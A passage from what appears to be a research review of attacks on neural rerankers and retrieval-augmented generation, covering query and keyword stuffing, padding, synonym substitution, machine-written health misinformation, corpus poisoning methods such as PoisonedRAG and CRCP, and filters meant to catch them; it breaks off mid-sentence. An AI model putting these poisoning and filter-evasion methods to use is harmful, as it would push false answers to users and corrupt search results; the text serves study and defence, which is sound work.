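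Stuffing works better when the passage is already fairly good. When Tamber and Lin put the query in front of passages that MonoT5-large had ranked fifth, 71.1% rose to first place. The same change raised GPT-4o's grade from 2 to 3 in 46.0% of cases and lowered it in about 6%. A legitimate but mediocre page about the Forth Bridge could therefore gain a lot from one extra line, even with a model that rejects passage B.

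### Words from the reranker's own prompt

MonoT5's input format creates another weakness. The model receives the query and the passage in a short template with the labels "Query", "Document" and "Relevant". Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, tested whether adding words from this template to a passage could raise its score. An attacker would not need to know the query, so the same edit could help a page in every search.

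In one experiment, MonoT5-base reranked the top 1,000 BM25 results for the 2019 and 2020 TREC queries, with one passage altered at a time. Adding five copies of "relevant" to the start of a passage moved it up by an average of 63.6 places on the 2019 queries, where 78% of passages rose, and 51.2 places on the 2020 queries. BM25 gave the altered passages no advantage because it scores only words that are in the query.

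The model is evidently sensitive to certain words near the start of a passage, for reasons that remain unclear. Other results from the same study count against the explanation that it treats the inserted word as a judgment of the passage's relevance. Adding "relevant: false" raised passages by 47.4 places, compared with 31.1 for "relevant: true". Adding "information", which is not in the template, raised passages by 57.4 places with MonoT5-base and by 111.7 with a smaller version.

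Inserting "relevant" hardly affected the largest version, which has 3 billion parameters, but inserting "important" raised its passages by 42.3 places. A larger model therefore does not necessarily resist this attack, though an attacker would have to find out which word works on each version.

An average gain of 60 places is also less serious than it sounds, because most of the 1,000 passages rank far below any realistic cut-off. Parry and colleagues found that passages near the top moved much less than those in the middle. They estimated the worst case by altering only irrelevant passages and choosing the most effective edit for each one. This lowered MonoT5's nDCG@10 on the 2019 queries from 0.70 to 0.67, so the top ten got somewhat worse.

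### Adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage

Passage C correctly states the year the bridge opened and then advertises a hotel. Tamber and Lin's sentence injection is similar. The table again gives the percentages for first place and the top five, here for relevant passages with one unrelated sentence added.

| Reranker | Sentence at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
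| MiniLM | 0.4 / 62.5 | 4.9 / 84.1 | 6.8 / 92.6 |
| MonoT5-base | 0.4 / 57.3 | 4.7 / 84.7 | 16.7 / 96.9 |
| MonoT5-large | 0.0 / 42.1 | 2.3 / 77.1 | 1.4 / 88.0 |
| RankT5-base | 7.2 / 74.4 | 4.9 / 85.4 | 14.2 / 97.3 |

The low first-place figures do not mean that the rerankers resisted the attack, because an altered copy had to outscore its own clean original to come first. Tamber and Lin added the unrelated sentence to the passage that the reranker had scored highest, and they kept the original among the candidates. If the sentence lowered the score even slightly, the copy fell to second place or below.

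With an advertisement at the end, the altered copy still ranked in the top five in 88% to 97% of cases, so at most three passages besides the original had overtaken it. In those cases, a RAG system with a cut-off of five would pass both versions to the language model, which would give the hotel exposure.

A stuffed random passage that ranks first has outranked every genuine candidate, including the best answer. MonoT5-base's 29.3% for stuffing is therefore a much more serious failure than its 16.7% for padding, where the top-ranked passage still contains the answer.

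An advertisement lowered a passage's score least when placed at the end, while the query usually raised it most when placed at the start. Both patterns would occur if these rerankers gave more weight to the start of a passage. More padding also lowered the scores. With two unrelated sentences at the start instead of one, the share of passages in MonoT5-base's top five fell from 57.3% to 34.8%.

MacAvaney and colleagues found in 2020 that padding can raise a passage's score. They added a sentence from an irrelevant document to the end of each passage. Among relevant passages, the share whose score clearly rose was larger than the share whose score clearly fell, by 13 percentage points with BERT and 27 with T5. With BM25, the share whose score clearly fell was larger by 18 points.

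This seems to conflict with Tamber and Lin's finding that the altered copy seldom beat its original. Two differences probably explain most of the gap. MacAvaney and colleagues took their sentences from documents retrieved for the same query, so some were on topic. They also altered all the relevant passages, whereas Tamber and Lin altered only the highest-scoring one, which had little room to improve.

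### When a language model writes the passage

An attacker can write a new passage instead of copying an existing page. Tamber and Lin asked GPT-4o to write ideal answers of about 50, 100 and 200 words to each query, then put an unrelated sentence at the start. MonoT5-base ranked these passages first in 30% to 36% of cases, compared with 0.4% for altered passages from the collection. RankT5-base ranked the GPT-4o passages first in 47% to 56% of cases.

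Much of that jump probably occurred because the collection held no clean copy of a newly written passage to compete with it. The top-five figures are a fairer comparison, and they rose too, from 57.3% to between 70% and 74% for MonoT5-base. Tamber and Lin attribute the advantage to coherent, complete writing. Length alone does not explain it, because even the 50-word passages usually beat those from the collection, which average 58 words.

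The same result is also relevant to an attacker who can edit a page on someone else's site. The edit replaces the clean original, so the altered version doesn't have to compete with it.

### What the judges and the larger models add

GPT-4o, which had rejected nearly all the stuffed text, gave the top grade to 53.2% of the relevant passages that opened with an unrelated sentence, and at least a 2 to 97.9% of them. Tamber and Lin count both figures as successes for the attacker, but a 2 is arguably correct, because the TREC scale allows that grade for an answer surrounded by other material, as in passage C. Only the top grades were too high, each by one grade.

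The pattern in those grades is harder to justify. GPT-4o gave more top grades when the unrelated sentence came at the start (53.2%) than at the end (30.6%), and slightly more when there were two such sentences instead of one. When GPT-4o had also written the passage, it gave the top grade 93% to 100% of the time. Llama-3.1 gave those same passages the top grade at most 23.3% of the time, so GPT-4o may have favoured its own style.

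Hateful sentences hardly changed the rerankers' results. Tamber and Lin compared such sentences from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hate speech, with ordinary sentences of similar length. All four rerankers placed passages with hateful openings in the top five slightly more often than passages with ordinary openings (68.0% against 64.7% for MonoT5-base, for example). This is disturbing but not surprising, because relevance labels contain no penalty for hate. GPT-4o, by contrast, gave the top grade less often to the hateful versions (41.4%) than to the ordinary ones (63.1%).

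Choosing a larger model is not a reliable defence. MonoT5-large was less vulnerable than MonoT5-base to unrelated sentences, but more vulnerable to the query placed in front of scrambled words. GPT-4o was by far the stronger of the two judges, but in every position it gave padded passages the top grade more often than Llama-3.1 did.

### Can a filter catch the altered text?

Stuffed text may rank well, but it is easy to spot. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, compared it with word substitution, in which the attacker replaces a few words with synonyms that score higher. This works because a neural model's score can depend heavily on a handful of words, and near-synonyms can affect it differently. The attacker sees only the order of the results, so they first train a stand-in model to imitate the target. They use it to find the words that matter most, then keep a synonym only if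 it improves the document's rank.

Wu and colleagues attacked a BERT reranker on two datasets, one of short passages and one of long documents, using 200 queries from each. For each query, they altered nine texts ranked between 11th and 100th. They counted any rise in rank as a success, which is much easier to achieve than reaching the top five.

| | Repeated query words | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
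| Passages that rose in rank | 99.5% | 91.4% |
| Long documents that rose in rank | 93.1% | 96.7% |
| Words changed in long documents | 12.8% | 4.0% |
| Judgements by human labellers that the document was unaltered | 6% | 85% |
| Documents flagged by a spam detector, from its most lenient to its strictest setting | 81.0–99.4% | 7.1–19.2% |

The labellers judged genuine documents to be unaltered 88% of the time, so they barely noticed the synonyms. Word substitution was about as effective as stuffing at raising a document's rank and far harder to detect. But it can damage the attacker's message. The labellers gave the altered documents only 1.37 out of 2 for keeping the original meaning.

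Later attacks add whole sentences and leave the original text unchanged. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write sentences that connect a page to a query, using a ranking model's feedback as the training signal. These sentences don't rely on repeated words, so a filter that counts repetition would miss them. They report that the resulting text ranks well with cross-encoders and LLM rerankers and largely escapes spam filters.

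As a more flexible filter, Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers, based on the language model ModernBERT, to tell altered passages from genuine ones. They trained both on the same examples of query and keyword injection, but for sentence injection they used ordinary MS MARCO sentences for one and hateful ToxiGen sentences for the other.

The classifier trained on ordinary sentences missed at most 2.2% of the passages with an inserted query and about 1% or less of those with an inserted ordinary sentence, except on TREC-COVID, where it missed 8.9%. The classifier trained on hateful sentences missed 12% to 26% of the passages with an inserted ordinary sentence. It also missed more than 10% of the inserted queries on SciFact and CLIMATE-FEVER, although both classifiers had the same training on queries.

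The false alarm rate also depended on the collection. The classifier trained on hateful sentences flagged 12.6% of FiQA's genuine passages, or more than 7,000 of the 57,638. Tamber and Lin suspect that it flagged the coarse language of online forums as injected hate. The other classifier flagged 3.2% of FiQA's genuine passages and 1.2% of MS MARCO's. Even at 1.2%, a filter would remove about 106,000 genuine passages from a collection of 8.8 million. An operator could reduce the harm by checking only the few passages above the cut-off, or by sending flagged passages to a person for review.

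Tamber and Lin conclude that these attacks are difficult to detect. The first classifier performed better than that conclusion suggests, but only against attacks made with the same procedure as its training examples. Neither classifier faced an adaptive attack, and Tamber and Lin acknowledge that a real attacker might blend the added text in more carefully.

They also gave GPT-4o stricter instructions not to award a 3 to a passage with unrelated content and to give a 0 if that content was harmful. On the 2019 queries, across all positions, the share given the top grade fell from 42.5% to 9.8% for passages with ordinary unrelated sentences and from 24.0% to 0.9% for those with hateful sentences. But the average difference between GPT-4o's grades and those of human assessors rose from 0.56 to 0.64 of a grade.

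### Rerankers released since 2025

The four rerankers Tamber and Lin tested all predate 2025. A literature search in October 2026 found no published test of stuffing or padding on the released Qwen3-Reranker or on recent rerankers from the BGE, Cohere or Jina families. Newer attack studies also often use older models. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), for example, tested its attack on two versions of MiniLM and on MonoT5-base.

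The closest evidence on a current model comes from Tamber and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small general language model, as a reranker on relevance labels. Before they trained it against any attack, inserting the query into an irrelevant passage ranked that passage first in 3.08% of cases. Tamber and Lin's four rerankers averaged between 2.3% and 7.0% for a single copy of the query in a random passage, across the three positions. The newer model falls within the older models' range, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different irrelevant passages and candidates.

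Adding an unrelated sentence raised the newer model's score for a relevant passage in 21.1% of cases. The older rerankers ranked the altered passage above the original in only 1% to 9% of cases, again averaged across positions. This difference does not show that the newer model is weaker, because Tamber and colleagues altered every passage that assessors had graded 3, including many with room to improve, and some of their insertions came from a language model.

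LLM rerankers may reward a different style of manipulation. *E-GEO* (2025) tested fourteen ways of rewriting online shops' product listings to manipulate their ranking, including keyword stuffing. It also took three sets of instructions, which asked for flattering, exaggerated or emotional writing, and improved them over six rounds using feedback from four rerankers. All three drifted towards asking for careful, factual prose, and each came to include phrases such as "neutral and trustworthy tone".

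## Why is a fluent false answer harder to catch than keyword stuffing?

Any reader can see that something is wrong with the keyword-stuffed passage B. The only fault in passage D, the short history, is that it says the Forth Bridge opened in 1910, and a reader needs some knowledge of the bridge to notice. The table compares the two passages on six properties that a detector could check.

| Property | B: keyword stuffing | D: false answer | What the detector needs |
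|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Extreme | Normal | The passage |
| Fluency | Poor | Good | The passage |
| Topical fit | Right words, no discussion | Good | Query and passage |
| Answers the query | No | Yes | Query and passage |
| Agreement with other sources | No claim to compare | Conflicts with them | Other passages about the bridge |
| Truth | No claim to check | False | Knowledge of the date |

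B fails the first four checks, while D fails only the last two. A model that scores one query and one passage at a time has all the input it needs for the first four. Training on relevance labels also makes it better at judging whether a passage fits the topic and answers the query. This training lowers B's score but helps D, which answers the question directly, so a more accurate reranker could rank D higher than a less accurate one.

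A listwise LLM reranker has several passages in its prompt, so it could in principle identify one whose date conflicts with the rest. But it is usually instructed to order passages by relevance, which doesn't require comparing their dates. Comparing them would also mislead the reranker if the attacker had planted more passages than honest authors had written.

### Two passages that differ only in the year

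Suppose someone copies passage D and changes 1910 to 1890, so that one version is false and the other true. There is a simple argument that a reranker can't reliably prefer the true one:

1. The reranker computes its score from the query and the passage alone.
2. The two passages are identical except for the year, so they are equally fluent, equally on topic and equally direct.
3. Relevance training did not teach the model to prefer the true version of a passage to a false one.
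4. The model has no other knowledge of when the bridge opened.

If all four premises hold, the two scores may still differ slightly, because the model receives different numbers as input. But the difference doesn't depend on which year is right, so over many such pairs the true version would score higher about half the time.

For a pointwise reranker, the first two premises hold by construction. The third depends more on the training data than on the loss formula. Suppose a training set contained the 1890 version as its marked passage and the 1910 version as a negative, with the other six passages scoring far below both. If the two versions scored equally, the loss would be log 2, or about 0.69, and training would push the scores apart. Enough pairs of this kind could teach a model something about truth. Such pairs are rare among ordinary hard negatives, because few web pages copy another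 page with one fact changed.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because the model may have learned the date during pre-training. That would help with famous facts, but not with a company's current refund policy or an event from last week.

A clean test would count how often a reranker scored the true version higher across thousands of pairs like this one. *Fact or Facsimile* (2025) describes a related experiment, in which retrievers built from large language models were substantially worse at factual questions than the models they came from. This suggests that training for retrieval had made the models' knowledge harder to use.

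The same study found that correct texts had higher similarity scores when a retriever ranked them correctly than when it did not (p < 0.01 for every model), and presents this as partial evidence that the models rely on surface similarity. The inference is weak because a text with a high score is more likely to rank first whatever the score measures. The comparison with the base models is better evidence, but a cross-encoder, which processes the query and passage together, may keep more of its base model's knowledge than a retriever does.

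### False health pages against accurate ones

Most ranking datasets don't label documents for truth, but TREC's Health Misinformation tracks of 2020 and 2021 do. Assessors judged each document's correctness and credibility as well as its usefulness. The 2020 questions concern treatments for COVID-19, such as "Can vitamin D cure COVID-19?", and the 2021 questions cover other conditions.

Bigdeli, Bagheri and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, used the 49 questions that had at least one helpful and one harmful document. For each question they took up to ten documents of each kind. They then had GPT-4o write false documents in several ways, one for every helpful document:

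- **Rewriting and paraphrasing.** The model reworded an existing harmful page.
- **Fact inversion.** It took a helpful page and reversed the claims.
- **Writing from scratch.** It received only the question and the wrong position to argue for.
- **Few-shot adversarial prompting (FSAP).** It saw a few real harmful pages as examples and then wrote a new one. The examples came either from the same question or from unrelated ones.

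Two cross-encoders, MonoBERT and MonoT5, and two OpenAI embedding models ranked the results. The main measure was the help-defeat rate, the average share of a question's helpful documents that a false document outranks.

| How GPT-4o wrote the false document | Help-defeat rate |
|---|---|
| Rewriting or paraphrasing | Often below 50% |
| Fact inversion | 59–72% |
| FSAP, examples from unrelated questions | About 90% on average, up to 97.2% (MonoT5, 2021 questions) |
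| From scratch | Up to 99.2% (an embedding model, 2020 questions) |

Fact inversion is the closest of these to the Forth Bridge pair. Suppose a ranker were completely indifferent to truth, so that every inverted document scored exactly the same as its original. With *n* helpful documents, the inverted copy of the best one would outrank *n* − 1 of them, the copy of the second best would outrank *n* − 2, and so on down to zero. The average help-defeat rate would then be

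$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{i}{n} = \frac{n-1}{2n}$$

which is 45% for ten helpful documents and less for fewer. If the rankers had penalised false claims and nothing else had changed, the rate would have fallen below that. It was at least 59%. GPT-4o probably changed more than the facts, however, and may have made the text more direct. The result therefore leaves room for a small penalty for falsehood, but any such penalty was too weak to offset what the documents gained from the rewriting.

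The FSAP documents also help test whether rank depends on truth, because many of them did not make the false claim. Using unrelated examples, GPT-4o wrote documents for the 2020 questions, but it judged that only 67.9% of them took the intended false position. When a smaller DeepSeek model wrote the documents, the share was 31.1%, yet their help-defeat rate was still about 95% or more with every ranker. Halving the share of documents that argued for the false position did not noticeably lower their ranks. This supports the argument from the bridge pair, but it also means the help-defeat rate overstates how much misinformation reached the top.

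The same problem affects the detection results. When Bigdeli and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag adversarial documents, it missed 82.9% of its own FSAP documents on the 2020 questions and 94.3% on the 2021 questions. Some of the documents it missed on the 2020 questions may have contained no false claim to flag.

GPT-4o did better on the documents it had written from scratch, which nearly always argued for the false position. It flagged more than half of those for the COVID-19 questions, but only 16.6% of those for the 2021 questions. A general language model can therefore catch some fluent falsehoods when asked to, perhaps most easily on subjects where its training data includes many corrections.

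### Fluent sentences that give no answer

Fluent text can also promote an existing page. *Led to Mislead*, by Bigdeli and colleagues, presents CRAFT, an attack that writes a single sentence and inserts it into a passage that ranks poorly. CRAFT rejects sentences that answer the query or contain it, so the inserted sentence has to raise the score through related vocabulary.

CRAFT was trained using feedback from one cross-encoder, a version of MiniLM, and its altered passages were then tested on four other rankers. The passages came from either ranks 51 to 100 or the last five places in MiniLM's ranking of 1,000 candidates. Each cell shows the percentage of passages that the stronger of two CRAFT models moved into the top ten, first from ranks 51 to 100 and then from the last five places.

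| Ranker | MS MARCO queries | TREC 2019 queries |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (cross-encoder) | 44.5 / 22.2 | 79.5 / 56.9 |
| ELECTRA (cross-encoder) | 43.1 / 17.0 | 76.2 / 53.7 |
| DistilRoBERTa (cross-encoder) | 43.1 / 23.5 | 72.3 / 52.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (embedding model) | 27.6 / 4.6 | 53.7 / 26.5 |
| RankZephyr (listwise LLM reranker) | 19.0 / 5.6 | 41.1 / 23.5 |

These are large effects for an insertion of about 20 tokens. On the TREC queries, more than half of the passages at the very bottom of MiniLM's ranking moved into its top ten. RankZephyr, which has 7 billion parameters, was about half as vulnerable as the cross-encoders on passages from the middle group, but still clearly vulnerable.

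CRAFT tries several sentences in several positions and keeps the version that the ranking model places highest, so an attacker who couldn't see any rankings would probably do worse.

The synonym attack from *PRADA*, which had improved the rank of most texts in Wu and colleagues' own test, did far worse here, bringing only 1.2% of the middle group into MiniLM's top ten on MS MARCO queries. It also damaged the writing. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, rose from 45.1 for the original passages to 118.4. CRAFT's altered passages had a perplexity of 42.5, slightly lower than the originals.

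CRAFT thus gets past checks for fluency and repetition, but it does not turn an unhelpful passage into an answer. A sufficiently careful judge of relevance could still reject most of these passages but would have no grounds for rejecting passage D.

### Do rankers prefer text written by language models?

Researchers disagree about whether neural rankers favour text written by a language model over human text with the same meaning, a tendency called source bias. If they do, an attacker raises a passage's rank just by having a model write it. The high help-defeat rates for FSAP seem to support the claim, as does Tamber and Lin's finding that passages by GPT-4o usually outranked passages from the collection.

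But GPT-4o also wrote the rewritten and paraphrased health documents, and many of these ranked below the harmful human-written pages. If the rankers generally preferred machine-written text, these documents would have ranked higher. Length is an unlikely explanation, because MacAvaney and colleagues found that neural rankers are mostly not biased towards longer documents.

A simpler explanation is that the most successful documents were written to answer the question. A model writing from scratch can address the query from the first line, whereas a paraphrase keeps the digressions of the original page. A person who wrote a page to answer one question might gain as much. This doesn't disprove source bias, since GPT-4o may have dropped useful details when it reworded the pages. MacAvaney and colleagues also found that the same language model can behave differently in different ranking designs,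 so source bias may exist in some rankers and not in others.

### Training a ranker to prefer correct evidence

A ranker can learn to prefer correct passages only if its training data labels which passages are correct. The health tracks provide a small number of such labels. Vera, a system entered in the 2020 track, combined relevance ranking with a second model trained to separate helpful documents from harmful ones.

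In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) took their labels from questions with known answers. Their concern was users who hold false beliefs, such as someone who asks how shark cartilage stops tumours. The passages most similar to that question may be ones that share its false premise. Liu and colleagues call this mismatch between similar and dependable evidence the "relevance-robustness gap".

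Their method, CoRM-RAG, values a passage *d* by how often it leads a language model *M* to the correct answer *y*, even when the question *x* includes a misleading addition δ:

$$U(d,x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\mathbf{1}\{M(x \oplus \delta,\, d) = y\}\big]$$

Computing this for every passage at search time would be far too slow, so they trained a cross-encoder to predict it.

1. A language model rewrote about 10,000 questions in five ways each. Some versions presupposed something false, as in "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?", and others added an irrelevant remark.
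2. A retriever fetched passages for the original question and for every rewritten version.
3. Another language model answered each rewritten question with one passage at a time. A passage that led to the correct answer in four of the five cases received a score of 0.8.
4. The cross-encoder learned to predict these scores from the question and the passage.

The table shows CoRM-RAG's percentage of correct final answers on ordinary questions from the Natural Questions dataset and on 3,610 misleading versions of them.

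| Ranker | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO | 46.1 | 40.9 | 5.2 |
| Cross-encoder trained on the misleading data with yes/no labels | 54.3 | 48.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o, asked to prefer relevant passages that correct misconceptions | 54.5 | 51.0 | 3.5 |
| CoRM-RAG | 53.9 | 52.6 | 1.3 |

CoRM-RAG beat the MS MARCO cross-encoder by 11.7 points on misleading questions. But it also won by 7.8 points on ordinary ones, probably in part because its training questions came from the same dataset as the test. The second cross-encoder is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same data as CoRM-RAG. CoRM-RAG had no advantage over it on ordinary questions but led by 4.6 points on misleading ones. GPT-4o came close to CoRM-RAG but took about 20 seconds per query, compared with about 0.2 for CoRM-RAG.

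CoRM-RAG's score was also better than the MS MARCO cross-encoder's for deciding when the system should decline to answer. Leaving out the 20% of misleading questions with the lowest CoRM-RAG scores raised accuracy from 52.6% to 62.0%, and leaving out half raised it to 78.0%. With the cross-encoder's scores, accuracy stayed nearly flat.

These tests used misleading questions but no planted false passages. This matters because CoRM-RAG still computes its score at search time from a question and a passage. Its training uses correct answers, which an ordinary reranker's does not, but no correct answer is available when a new question arrives. Liu and colleagues suggest that it learns to recognise features such as clarity and factual density, both of which a skilled attacker can provide. Passage D is clear and full of specific claims, so it might score well.

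### What a false passage does to the answer

A false passage that gets past the reranker can still fail if the language model ignores it. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, using the same health questions and the false documents from the FSAP experiments. They gave six language models one document at a time and counted how often the answer was correct about whether the treatment worked. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that two of the models gave to neutrally worded questions.

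| Document supplied | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Helpful | 98.2 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Harmful, written by people | 37.7 | 43.4 | 70.3 | 80.2 |
| Fact inversion | 34.5 | 37.1 | 78.8 | 82.9 |
| FSAP, unrelated examples | 20.5 | 25.3 | 59.6 | 73.6 |
| From scratch | 4.4 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 31.1 |

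The figures without a document are rough because they come from only 27 general health questions and 22 COVID-19 questions, but the drop is large. GPT-4.1 answered most of the general health questions correctly without a document, then gave the wrong position almost every time after receiving one document written to mislead it. This also bears on the fourth premise of the bridge argument, because a model may have learned a fact and still not use it when a document contradicts it. A reranker built on a model that has learned the 1890 date might therefore score the 1910 passage just as highly.

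The models resisted false claims about COVID-19 better than false claims about other conditions. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers paid special attention to the pandemic when training models to avoid misinformation. If so, the results for other conditions are a better guide for subjects on which false claims have been publicly corrected less, such as whether toothpaste cures pimples.

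GPT-4.1's accuracy without a document also fell, from 88.9% to 66.7%, when general health questions were worded to presuppose the wrong answer. A helpful document raised it to 93.0%, which supports Liu and colleagues' idea that good evidence can correct a user's mistaken belief.

GPT-5, the newest model in the study, came out in August 2025, and later models may be harder to mislead. A single false document is also close to the worst case, because the model has nothing to compare it with. Amirshahi and colleagues found that answers could remain accurate when helpful documents were present as well. When GPT-4.1 received one helpful and one misleading document, their order made almost no difference.

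The danger is therefore greatest when false passages push accurate ones below the cut-off. If a question has ten accurate passages and each false one outranks nine of them, four false passages leave only one accurate passage in the top five.

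## How many poisoned passages does a reranking stage stop?

Most researchers who study corpus poisoning have attacked systems with no reranker, so their success rates may overstate the danger to systems that have one. In two studies from 2026, pipelines with a reranker stopped 19% to 85% of the static attacks that succeeded without one. Static attacks use passages written without regard to the reranker. The pipelines stopped only 1% to 16% of otherwise successful adaptive attacks, in which the attacker used a reranker's scores to shape the text.

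### Passages built for a vector search

Zhong and colleagues built some of the first poisoned passages for vector retrievers in 2023. They repeatedly replaced words in a passage, guided by the retriever's gradient, which estimates how much each replacement would raise the passage's similarity to a query. One passage could serve many queries, because a vector retriever uses the same passage vector *E*(*d*) for all of them. If similarity is the dot product of the two vectors, the passage's average score over a set *Q* of queries is

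$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E(q)\cdot E(d) = \bar{E}\cdot E(d)$$

where *Ē* is the average of the query vectors. For a group of similar queries, the attacker therefore needs only one passage whose vector points in roughly the same direction as *Ē*. Nothing in this score rewards grammar, so the result is often gibberish.

These passages reached the search results but carried no particular false answer. In PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues, 2025), each passage has one part that gets it retrieved and another that leads the language model to a particular false answer. An attacker who can't see inside the retriever uses the query itself as the first part, assuming that no text resembles the query more closely. The attack adds five such passages per question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that it works only when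 these passages outnumber the accurate ones in the results.

The attack in *Joint-GCG*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, uses gradients from both the retriever and the language model, so the same edits raise a poisoned passage's rank and make the false answer more likely.

Jiachen Qian reran these earlier attacks under the same conditions as his own attack in *SilentRetrieval*. He planted one poisoned passage for each of 3,452 questions from the Natural Questions dataset in a collection of 361,000 passages, and used no reranker. GPT-4 judged whether the system's answer endorsed the false claim. The last column gives perplexity, which averaged 28.4 for genuine passages.

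| Attack | Reached the top ten | Answer endorsed the false claim | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 72.3% | 38.4% | 847.2 |
| PoisonedRAG | 78.6% | 48.2% | 412.6 |
| Joint-GCG | 81.2% | 62.8% | 156.3 |
| SilentRetrieval | 84.6% | 57.5% | 32.4 |

PoisonedRAG's original tests found an attack success rate of 97%, about twice the figure here. They used five passages per question and counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output.

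### Why a cross-encoder may reject these passages

Gradient-built text exploits the quirks of one encoder, so an edit that raises that encoder's similarity score doesn't necessarily raise a cross-encoder's score. Gibberish is also unlikely to score well with a model trained to give high scores to passages that answer the query. The attacker can't use the shortcut in the formula above either, because a cross-encoder has no fixed passage vector to align with an average query.

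This argument is weaker for PoisonedRAG. Its passages open with the query and continue with a false answer, and cross-encoders tended to score passages higher for both features in Tamber and Lin's tests and the health experiments. A reranker should therefore stop gibberish passages built with gradient-based methods more often than PoisonedRAG passages.

### Adding chunks and a reranker

Nie and colleagues tested two attacks, PoisonedRAG and Joint-GCG, first on a system with only a retriever and a language model. They then added two stages at once, cutting documents into chunks before the search and reranking the results afterwards with MonoT5 or BGE-Reranker-Base. They counted an attack as successful when the system's answer matched the one the attacker wanted.

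With GPT-4o answering Natural Questions, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 88.2% to 13.3% for PoisonedRAG, from 94.3% to 32.2% for Joint-GCG, and from 90.2% to 15.1% for The RAG Paradox, all of which are static attacks. On two other datasets and with five other language models, the ASR of these three attacks always fell to between 12% and 37%. Under PoisonedRAG, the share of GPT-4o's responses that contained the correct answer rose from 32.6% to 40.3%, close to the 45.1% that the full pipeline achieved without poisoning.

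Nie and colleagues then tested an adaptive attack of their own, Chunk-aware and Rerank-Consistent Poisoning (CRCP). GPT-4o writes a fluent passage that supports the false answer, and a program edits its words to improve four scores:

- similarity to the query according to a vector retriever;
- relevance according to a cross-encoder;
- "coherence", which is the average similarity between the words in a chunk and the query;
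- stability when the boundaries between chunks move.

CRCP's attack success rate barely changed, from 92.8% in the simple system to 92.2% in the full one. Nie and colleagues say a cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO is good enough if the attacker has no stand-in from the target reranker's family, but the table they cite as evidence contains different results.

### Problems with these figures

The reranker may not have caused the large falls, because Nie and colleagues' main comparison adds chunking at the same time. Chunking alone can split a two-part passage. The question "In what year did the Forth Bridge open?" has 39 characters, which leaves 89 in a 128-character chunk. If the false date comes after that, one chunk contains the question with no answer, and the next contains the date, perhaps without the name of the bridge.

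To measure this damage, Nie and colleagues divided the similarity score of a document's best chunk by that of the whole document. They report that chunks reliably survive reranking when this ratio is at least 0.70. With chunks of 128 characters, PoisonedRAG's median ratio was 0.32, and all of its documents fell below 0.70. With chunks of 512 characters, the median rose by about 0.39, to roughly 0.71, so about half of the documents should have survived.

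Nie and colleagues don't state which chunk size produced their main results. It was probably 512 characters, because in their separate test of chunk sizes, which used GPT-4o on Natural Questions, CRCP succeeded 89% to 94% of the time at that size and at most 88% of the time with smaller chunks. But if the static attacks also ran with 512-character chunks, PoisonedRAG's 13% attack success rate is surprisingly low.

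The ratio of 0.32 is also hard to explain. A short chunk that begins with the query should resemble the query more than the whole document does, so the ratio should be near or above 1. PoisonedRAG also did worse than Joint-GCG in the full pipeline, although its passages have more of the features that cross-encoders usually score highly.

Nie and colleagues' explanation of why CRCP works also has problems. They removed one part of the attack at a time and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on Natural Questions with GPT-4o.

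| Version of CRCP | ASR |
|---|---|
| Complete | 92.2% |
| Without boundary stability | 61.3% |
| Without the reranker's score | 55.8% |
| Without "coherence" | 43.4% |
| With the retriever's score only | 14.2% |

The paper's text calls the reranker's score the most important component and reports a 19-point drop when coherence is removed. In its table, removing coherence causes a 48.8-point drop, compared with 36.4 points for removing the reranker's score. Removing boundary stability causes a 30.9-point drop in the table but an 11-point drop in the text. "Coherence" here measures similarity to the query, so the most damaging change was removing a second measure of relevance.

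Nie and colleagues also varied how much weight the attack gives to the reranker's score. They report that the ASR stays at 91.5% or above for weights from 1.0 to 3.0, but their table shows 71.6% at 1.0. At a weight of 0.5, the ASR is 45.7%, lower than the roughly 56% that CRCP achieved with the reranker's score removed. This suggests that a little guidance from the reranker is worse for the attack than none, which they don't explain.

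The test also lacks an important control, the GPT-4o passage before the program edits it. Rerankers already tend to score ordinary false-answer passages like this one highly, so it might do almost as well as CRCP without any gradients. If so, an attacker could beat the reranker simply by asking a language model for a direct answer.

These problems make the exact percentages unreliable. The direction of the main result is more credible, partly because *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a 2026 paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, reports the same pattern. According to its summary, reranking made earlier attacks much less effective, but a new attack that made very small changes to readable, misleading documents worked better than the earlier ones across several datasets, language models and rerankers. This attack could remain dangerous with only one malicious document in the collection.

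### A much smaller fall for SilentRetrieval

The reranker appears far less protective in Qian's results. *SilentRetrieval* starts with the genuine passage that ranks first for a question and changes some of its words, while a limit on perplexity keeps the text fluent. A language model then adds a sentence containing the false claim. When Qian added a small cross-encoder, MiniLM-L6, the share of these passages ranked in the top ten fell from 84.6% to 73.2%. Two larger rerankers, MiniLM-L12 and MonoT5-base, lowered it to 68.9% and 68.4%.

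The language model received only the top five passages, so the hit rate there matters more. It fell from 76.8% to 62.4% with MiniLM-L6, a reduction of 19%. The ASR fell by the same proportion, from 57.5% to 46.8%. The reranker therefore seems to have helped only by removing some poisoned passages, and those that remained were about as likely to change the answer as before.

Several differences between the two studies could explain why Qian's reranker stopped so much less:

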